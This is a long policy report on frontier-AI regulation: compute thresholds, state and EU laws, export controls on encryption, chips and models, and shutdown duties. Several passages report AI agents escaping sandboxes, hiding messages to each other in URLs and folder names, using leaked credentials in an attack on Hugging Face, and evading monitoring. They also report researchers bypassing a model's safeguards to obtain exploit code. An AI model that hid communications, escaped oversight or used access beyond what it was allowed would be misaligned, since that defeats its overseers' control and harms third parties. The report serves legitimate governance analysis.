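Increasing the number of agents is also enough to make a barrier more likely to fail. In an invented example, each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A single agent will almost certainly stay inside, so a regulator that tested only one would approve the sandbox. But if 20,000 agents try separately, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86%. If that agent can leave a note for the others, all 20,000 may follow.

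### Three cases for a connection limit

A law that let a model read the web but not write to it would still leave the model ways to write. To read a page, the model has to send the page's address to a server, and the address can contain a message. OpenAI found agents in training leaving notes for each other in the addresses they requested. A model can also find the means to write in what it reads, as when one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. A model that couldn't write at all would have to work from a stored copy of the web, which would lack today's news and prices.

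A model with no connections can still affect other systems if it **writes code for others to run**. When an engineer copies its program into a company's payment system, the program can reach everything the payment system can reach, though the model has complied with the limit. The Hugging Face attack began in a similar way, with a dataset that caused the company's own servers to run the agents' instructions. A law would have to restrict what the code can reach when it runs, or require someone to review it first. Reviewers of AI-written code face the same shortage of time as other human overseers.

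**Two permitted agents that exchange messages** are the hardest case. One agent can read a company's confidential email but has no internet access, while the other can post on the internet but can't open the email. If the first sends the second a summary of the email, the second can publish it, even though each agent complies with its own limit. The OpenAI agents built their first message board using a login to the package service that the company had given to all of them, so they didn't need to break into anything.

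A law could close this gap by treating agents that can exchange messages as one system with all their connections. But in an office where 40 agents share a calendar, every agent would count as having access to the payroll, the customer database and the internet. The office would have to cut the agents off from each other or inspect what passes between them. Inspection would also have to catch messages hidden in places meant for something else, such as folder names, where the OpenAI agents put theirs in July.

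## Thresholds of computing power and capability

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to identify the most capable models before anyone builds them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The law sets a threshold, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and places duties on whoever trains a model above it.

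### Why lawmakers count operations

Nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained, but developers plan how much computing power they will use months ahead. Research since 2020 has found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers train larger ones on more text. Computing power is therefore an early, rough guide to capability, and outsiders can in principle check it against chip purchases and electricity bills.

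A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

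6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, is close to this example. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Meta reported that the training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector could also start from the hardware. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the example takes 25 million chip-hours, or about 65 days on 16,000 chips.

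The formula covers only the main training run. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of either would bring the example up to 10²⁶. A start-up does not become a "frontier developer" just by fine-tuning someone else's model that is above that threshold, because the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, that much computing power.

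### What each law attaches to its line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, along with their measures to protect the models and the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model exceeded the threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reporting.

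| Rule | Line in FLOP | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Applies to new models since August 2, 2025, and to older ones from August 2, 2027 |
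| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a statement to file with the state | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

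EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, if more than 10²⁵ FLOP were used to train it. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results and number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

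Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to the safety and security chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, look for warning signs such as a tendency to deceive or to resist oversight, and hold the model back if the risk exceeds that level.

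The code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this category more easily than any in SB 53, but it is less clear whether the duty covers a research model the developer never released.

All three American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act copies most of SB 53 but raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $1 million to $3 million (New York State Senate, 2026).

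The RAISE Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the only information the act lists for the statement is the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and no other state requires such audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Whistleblower protections and the duty to file a disclosure with the state start a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

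### Disclosure instead of a cap

None of these laws sets a maximum capability, and caps on training compute appear only in proposals such as draft treaties. If a large developer's tests show that its new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the result when it releases the model, though it may redact details for public safety. The developer must also follow its own framework. If the framework rules out release, releasing the model anyway could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The developer could also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

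Earlier bills went further and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 included this ban, as did the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt by its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to reach similar goals through transparency instead of direct rules on how companies operate. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Critics had called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

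The case for disclosure is that governments don't yet know enough to set good limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying it out, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It argues that rules made too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. It adds that California still needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents.

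### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law.

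The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definitions help to explain why the attack was not covered. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if its behaviour shows that such a risk has materially increased. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, it failed in this case, because the state had no right to a report on the best-known incident of the year.

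Wiener calls the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had fought an earlier version of the law, now wants California to strengthen it. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If SB 53 does not cover the attack, any case against OpenAI would have to rest on other laws.

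From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but Congress has passed no such law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of a three-year version in June 2026.

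On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin of Florida introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the bills on autonomous weapons, it will lapse when this Congress ends unless it passes first.

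President Trump's December 2025 order left the state laws in force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Lawsuits have had a more immediate effect. A case involving Elon Musk's company xAI paused enforcement of Colorado's AI Act, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that enforcement was still on hold under the replacement act. Colorado's law covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so the case does not settle whether states may regulate frontier models.

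### A line in FLOP or in dollars

Some bills set a threshold in money, either instead of one in operations or alongside it. The RAISE Act originally covered only models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The AI Kill Switch Act would also use a money threshold.

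A threshold in dollars can be compared with one in computing power by estimating how much computation the money buys. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a lower rental price, the same money buys more computation.

| Price per chip-hour | What $100 million buys | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
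|---|---|---|
| $3 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $208 million |
| $2 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $139 million |
| $1 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $69 million |
| $0.50 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $35 million |

In 2025 many cloud companies rented out Nvidia's H100, a chip with roughly this performance, for $2 to $3 an hour. A newer chip that does twice the work for the same rent halves the price of a given amount of computing.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed FLOP threshold covers companies with smaller budgets, while a fixed dollar threshold exempts increasingly large training runs. If a law covers only models that exceed both, as the original RAISE Act did, the threshold that is harder to reach determines which models are covered. At $2 per chip-hour, every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP also costs more than $100 million, so the dollar threshold has no effect. Below about $1.44 per chip-hour, it starts to exempt some models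 that exceed the FLOP threshold.

The cost of training is also harder to measure than the computing power used. A company that owns its chips pays no rent for them, and a cloud company can charge its own laboratory any price. SB 1047 therefore calculated cost using average market prices at the start of training.

SB 53's revenue test is meant to spare small companies the paperwork. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The test counts sales in the previous calendar year, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would not be a "large" developer. It would still have to report critical incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

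### How thresholds age

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. Only a few models were above 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2025, according to outside estimates cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Both counts are more than a year old, and many developers no longer publish their training compute.

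Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. If the law instead covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the number of new models covered each year would be steadier, at 14 to 16 in their median forecast.

Over time, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, warns that a fixed line will miss efficient new models and still cover inefficient old ones. It puts the doubling time for training efficiency at 16 months. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A capability that takes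 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in four years at the slower rate, and about 1.6 × 10²⁴, well below even the EU's line, at the faster one.

An early example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, yet V3 did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

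Developers can also add abilities after training by giving a model tools, better instructions or more time to work on each problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it studied improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ and remain below the American threshold. SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but not the computing a model uses when it runs.

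### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what safeguards a model needs. Used as a filter, a threshold spares thousands of small developers from testing for catastrophic risks. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to be useful even as a filter.

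A threshold works best when someone can correct its mistakes. The European Commission can add a model that falls below its threshold or exempt one above it, but the state laws in California and New York give no agency that power. An early version of California's law, SB 53, would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covers. Legislators replaced this with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a guard against the law covering more developers as more models cross the threshold, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

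It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. If the law is meant to cover the frontier, where new abilities usually appear first, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. The Department of Technology's instructions to keep the definition fitted to models "at the frontier" suggest this approach. But if the law is meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because producing that ability takes less computing power every year. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

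A law could instead base its threshold on a model's tested abilities, which are closer to what legislators care about. SB 53 does this in part. It requires each large developer to describe the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, but the developer chooses them. A threshold set by the state would need a standard test, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities. A developer would also have to train a model before learning whether the law covered it. Testing can be dangerous too, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

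*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating developers instead of models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This rule would cover a laboratory with no sales, and a company could not escape it by training more efficiently, but it would miss a small team that fine-tunes a powerful model released by others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was sceptical of thresholds based only on the developer and recommended combining compute with other measures.

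## Export controls on encryption, chips and models

An export control, unlike a compute threshold, restricts who may receive a model or the chips needed to train it. The seller must get a licence from its government before sending a listed item abroad. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export.

Export controls have been the most direct legal attempt to hold back a computing technology. The United States used them to restrict encryption until it relaxed the rules in 2000. It has used them to restrict AI chips since 2022, and it applied them to two AI models for 18 days in June 2026.

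### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the US Munitions List, which covers tanks and missiles, also included most encryption software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted other countries' armies and governments to keep using codes it could break.

From 1992, companies could quickly get permission to export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, so a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take about 10²² years.

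American companies had to weaken their products for everyone or make two versions. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the American version and 40-bit keys in the foreign one. Many Americans used the weaker version too, because getting the stronger one took extra paperwork. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the foreign version in eight days, mostly with idle office workstations. The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to guess only 40.

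The rules treated code on a disk differently from code on paper. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs, then refused him a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, used this difference by printing its source code as books and scanning the pages in Europe. PGP had been on the internet since 1991. Its author, Phil Zimmermann, spent about three years under criminal investigation, which ended in 1996 without charges.

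Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A district judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed 2–1 in May 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government rewrote the export rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that code is protected speech. Neither case ended in a final ruling against export controls, so it remains unclear whether the First Amendment limits such controls on AI. A court might not extend this protection to model weights (a trained model's parameters), because nobody can read an argument or idea in billions of numbers.

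By the late 1990s the limits were also failing. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. From January 2000, American companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a one-time review, except to embargoed countries. Anyone could publish encryption source code after notifying the government.

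The controls clearly changed what companies sold, and people who used the browser they were given got weak encryption. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether the controls kept strong encryption from the armies and governments they targeted, which could have downloaded PGP.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption outlasted the law. Many websites kept supporting "export-grade" keys so that old browsers could connect, and administrators left the setting on long after anyone needed it. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit the weak keys.

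The FREAK flaw let an attacker on the same network, for example in a café, alter a browser's opening message to a website so that it requested export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit public key, the longest that the 1990s export rules allowed for that type of key. Because of a bug, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted this key even though they had requested a strong one. The attacker could then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates still offered such keys.

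Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, attacked a different method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. Adrian and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), spent a week on calculations for that prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute. They estimated that this exposed 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. It is unclear whether anyone had used either flaw before researchers published it.

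### What the chip rules control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first AI chip rule in October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded limits on both its processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections and selling the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

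In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed that gap by dropping the connection test. The main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 2023 limit was 4,800, and it was lower for chips with high performance for their area.

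The rules have since grown stricter and looser by turns.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls reach more foreign-made items and the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing. The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce it |
| April to August 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, needs a licence. Washington approves sales again in July, then agrees to take 15% of the revenue |
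| January 2026 | Chips such as Nvidia's H200 move from presumed refusal to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The January 2026 change was large because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The conditions include testing in the United States and checks against unauthorised remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, according to the rule in the Federal Register.

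Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were barred from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre without any chips entering China.

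The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 still regulates the chips, requiring a licence to export or transfer them if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that the duty also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already serve them have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

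Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the useful computing rate assumed earlier for each chip, they would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been 2.7 times the limit.

Dille calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal over the former Nvidia chief executive's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). Megaspeed told reporters that it takes American export law "extremely seriously" (AP, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026).

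### Have the chip controls worked?

The best evidence that the controls have worked is China's shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The controls on chipmaking equipment are probably part of the reason.

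Chinese developers describe the shortage too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot has an interest in looser rules, but the November rule will test its forecast.

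Smuggling reduces the effect of chip export controls by an uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips as fast as an H100 worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. Smuggled chips are also likely to be scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for a large training run.

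The shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller or about the same. American companies spend much more on data centres, so they would probably have more computing power in any case.

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Chinese companies took 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share fell to 55%, according to The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia*. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose 453% that year, according to Caixin Global (2026). Jensen Huang told CNBC (2026) in May that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode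 reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But running a finished model is easier than training one, and DeepSeek had trouble training on Huawei's chips in 2025.

American law is no longer the only barrier to Nvidia's chip sales in China. On May 14, 2026, the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The total could have reached 750,000 chips, several times the central estimate of the number smuggled in a year. The Deep Dive reports that China chose not to order them. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

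### The 18-day control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, contained the first American export control on model weights. The control covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

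In between, the Commerce Department used a letter to impose export controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either one "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026).

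According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US order could not restrict. Anthropic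 ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted. But four House members, two from each party, also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

On June 26 a second letter allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government more early access to future models. The order therefore changed Anthropic's behaviour, but if older models could do the same work, it probably did little to reduce the danger.

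The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that its own published opinions said remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The department relied partly on a law about emerging technologies, and the four House members asked whether it had met that law's consultation and public notice requirements. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had conducted a review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. No court appears to have decided whether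 the department may issue such an order again.

### China's draft list

China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, the kind of access that Lutnick's letter stopped.

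The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, but a company releasing the weights of a new restricted model might still have to apply first. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The list is not yet final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

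### Physical goods and copied software

A smuggler has to buy and ship every chip. Each one serves a limited number of users and becomes outdated within a few years, so the buyer needs a continuing supply. A control that stops half of the chips halves the computing power the buyer gains. Some treaty proposals would register chips because they can be counted and come from a handful of factories.

An export control on software fails if even one copy gets out, so a control that stopped 99 out of 100 attempts to copy PGP would still have failed. The investigation of Zimmermann could not recall any of the copies already released. The encryption rules restrained companies such as Netscape, which regulators could identify and find and which had products to sell, but they did very little to stop the code from spreading.

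Unlike encryption software, AI models need powerful hardware, which helps regulators. PGP ran on a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable hard drive, but running it takes about eight H200 chips just to hold it in memory. Someone who copies the weights still needs chips, and serving millions of users takes many thousands of them. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely people use a copied model, but they can't prevent the copying.

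A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control than chips or copied software. Anthropic could cut off all its users within hours because none of them had the weights. Nobody can cut off the users of a model whose weights are public. The American encryption rules of 2000, the Diffusion Rule and China's draft all treat published material more leniently.

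## Duties to be able to shut an AI system down

A shutdown duty would require a company to keep the ability to shut down its AI systems. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June 2026, but no American law required it to keep that ability. Some proposals also let an official order a company to shut a system down in an emergency. Such an order achieves little if the shutdown mechanism doesn't work, but a company with a working mechanism may decide not to use it. For example, OpenAI's staff let the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face continue after an alert.

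### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a shutdown duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the finished model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running such a model. The bill let the developer decide when to shut a model down, but required it to write down the conditions in advance and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

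The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, because open-source developers had objected that they could not switch off a model on somebody else's computer. If Meta had released a covered model for download, it would have had to be able to shut down its own service, but not the copies that other companies were running. A duty covering every copy would have made releasing such a model close to illegal, but the narrower duty left out the copies that are hardest to stop.

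Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He did not mention the shutdown duty in his veto message, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

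SB 53 dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down. The closest equivalent in force is a power held by the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. The AI Act does not require providers to have built a quick way to take these steps.

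### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had played a part in the attack on Hugging Face. As of December 2026, the bill does not appear to have left committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

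The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only companies that operate a covered system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer that system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

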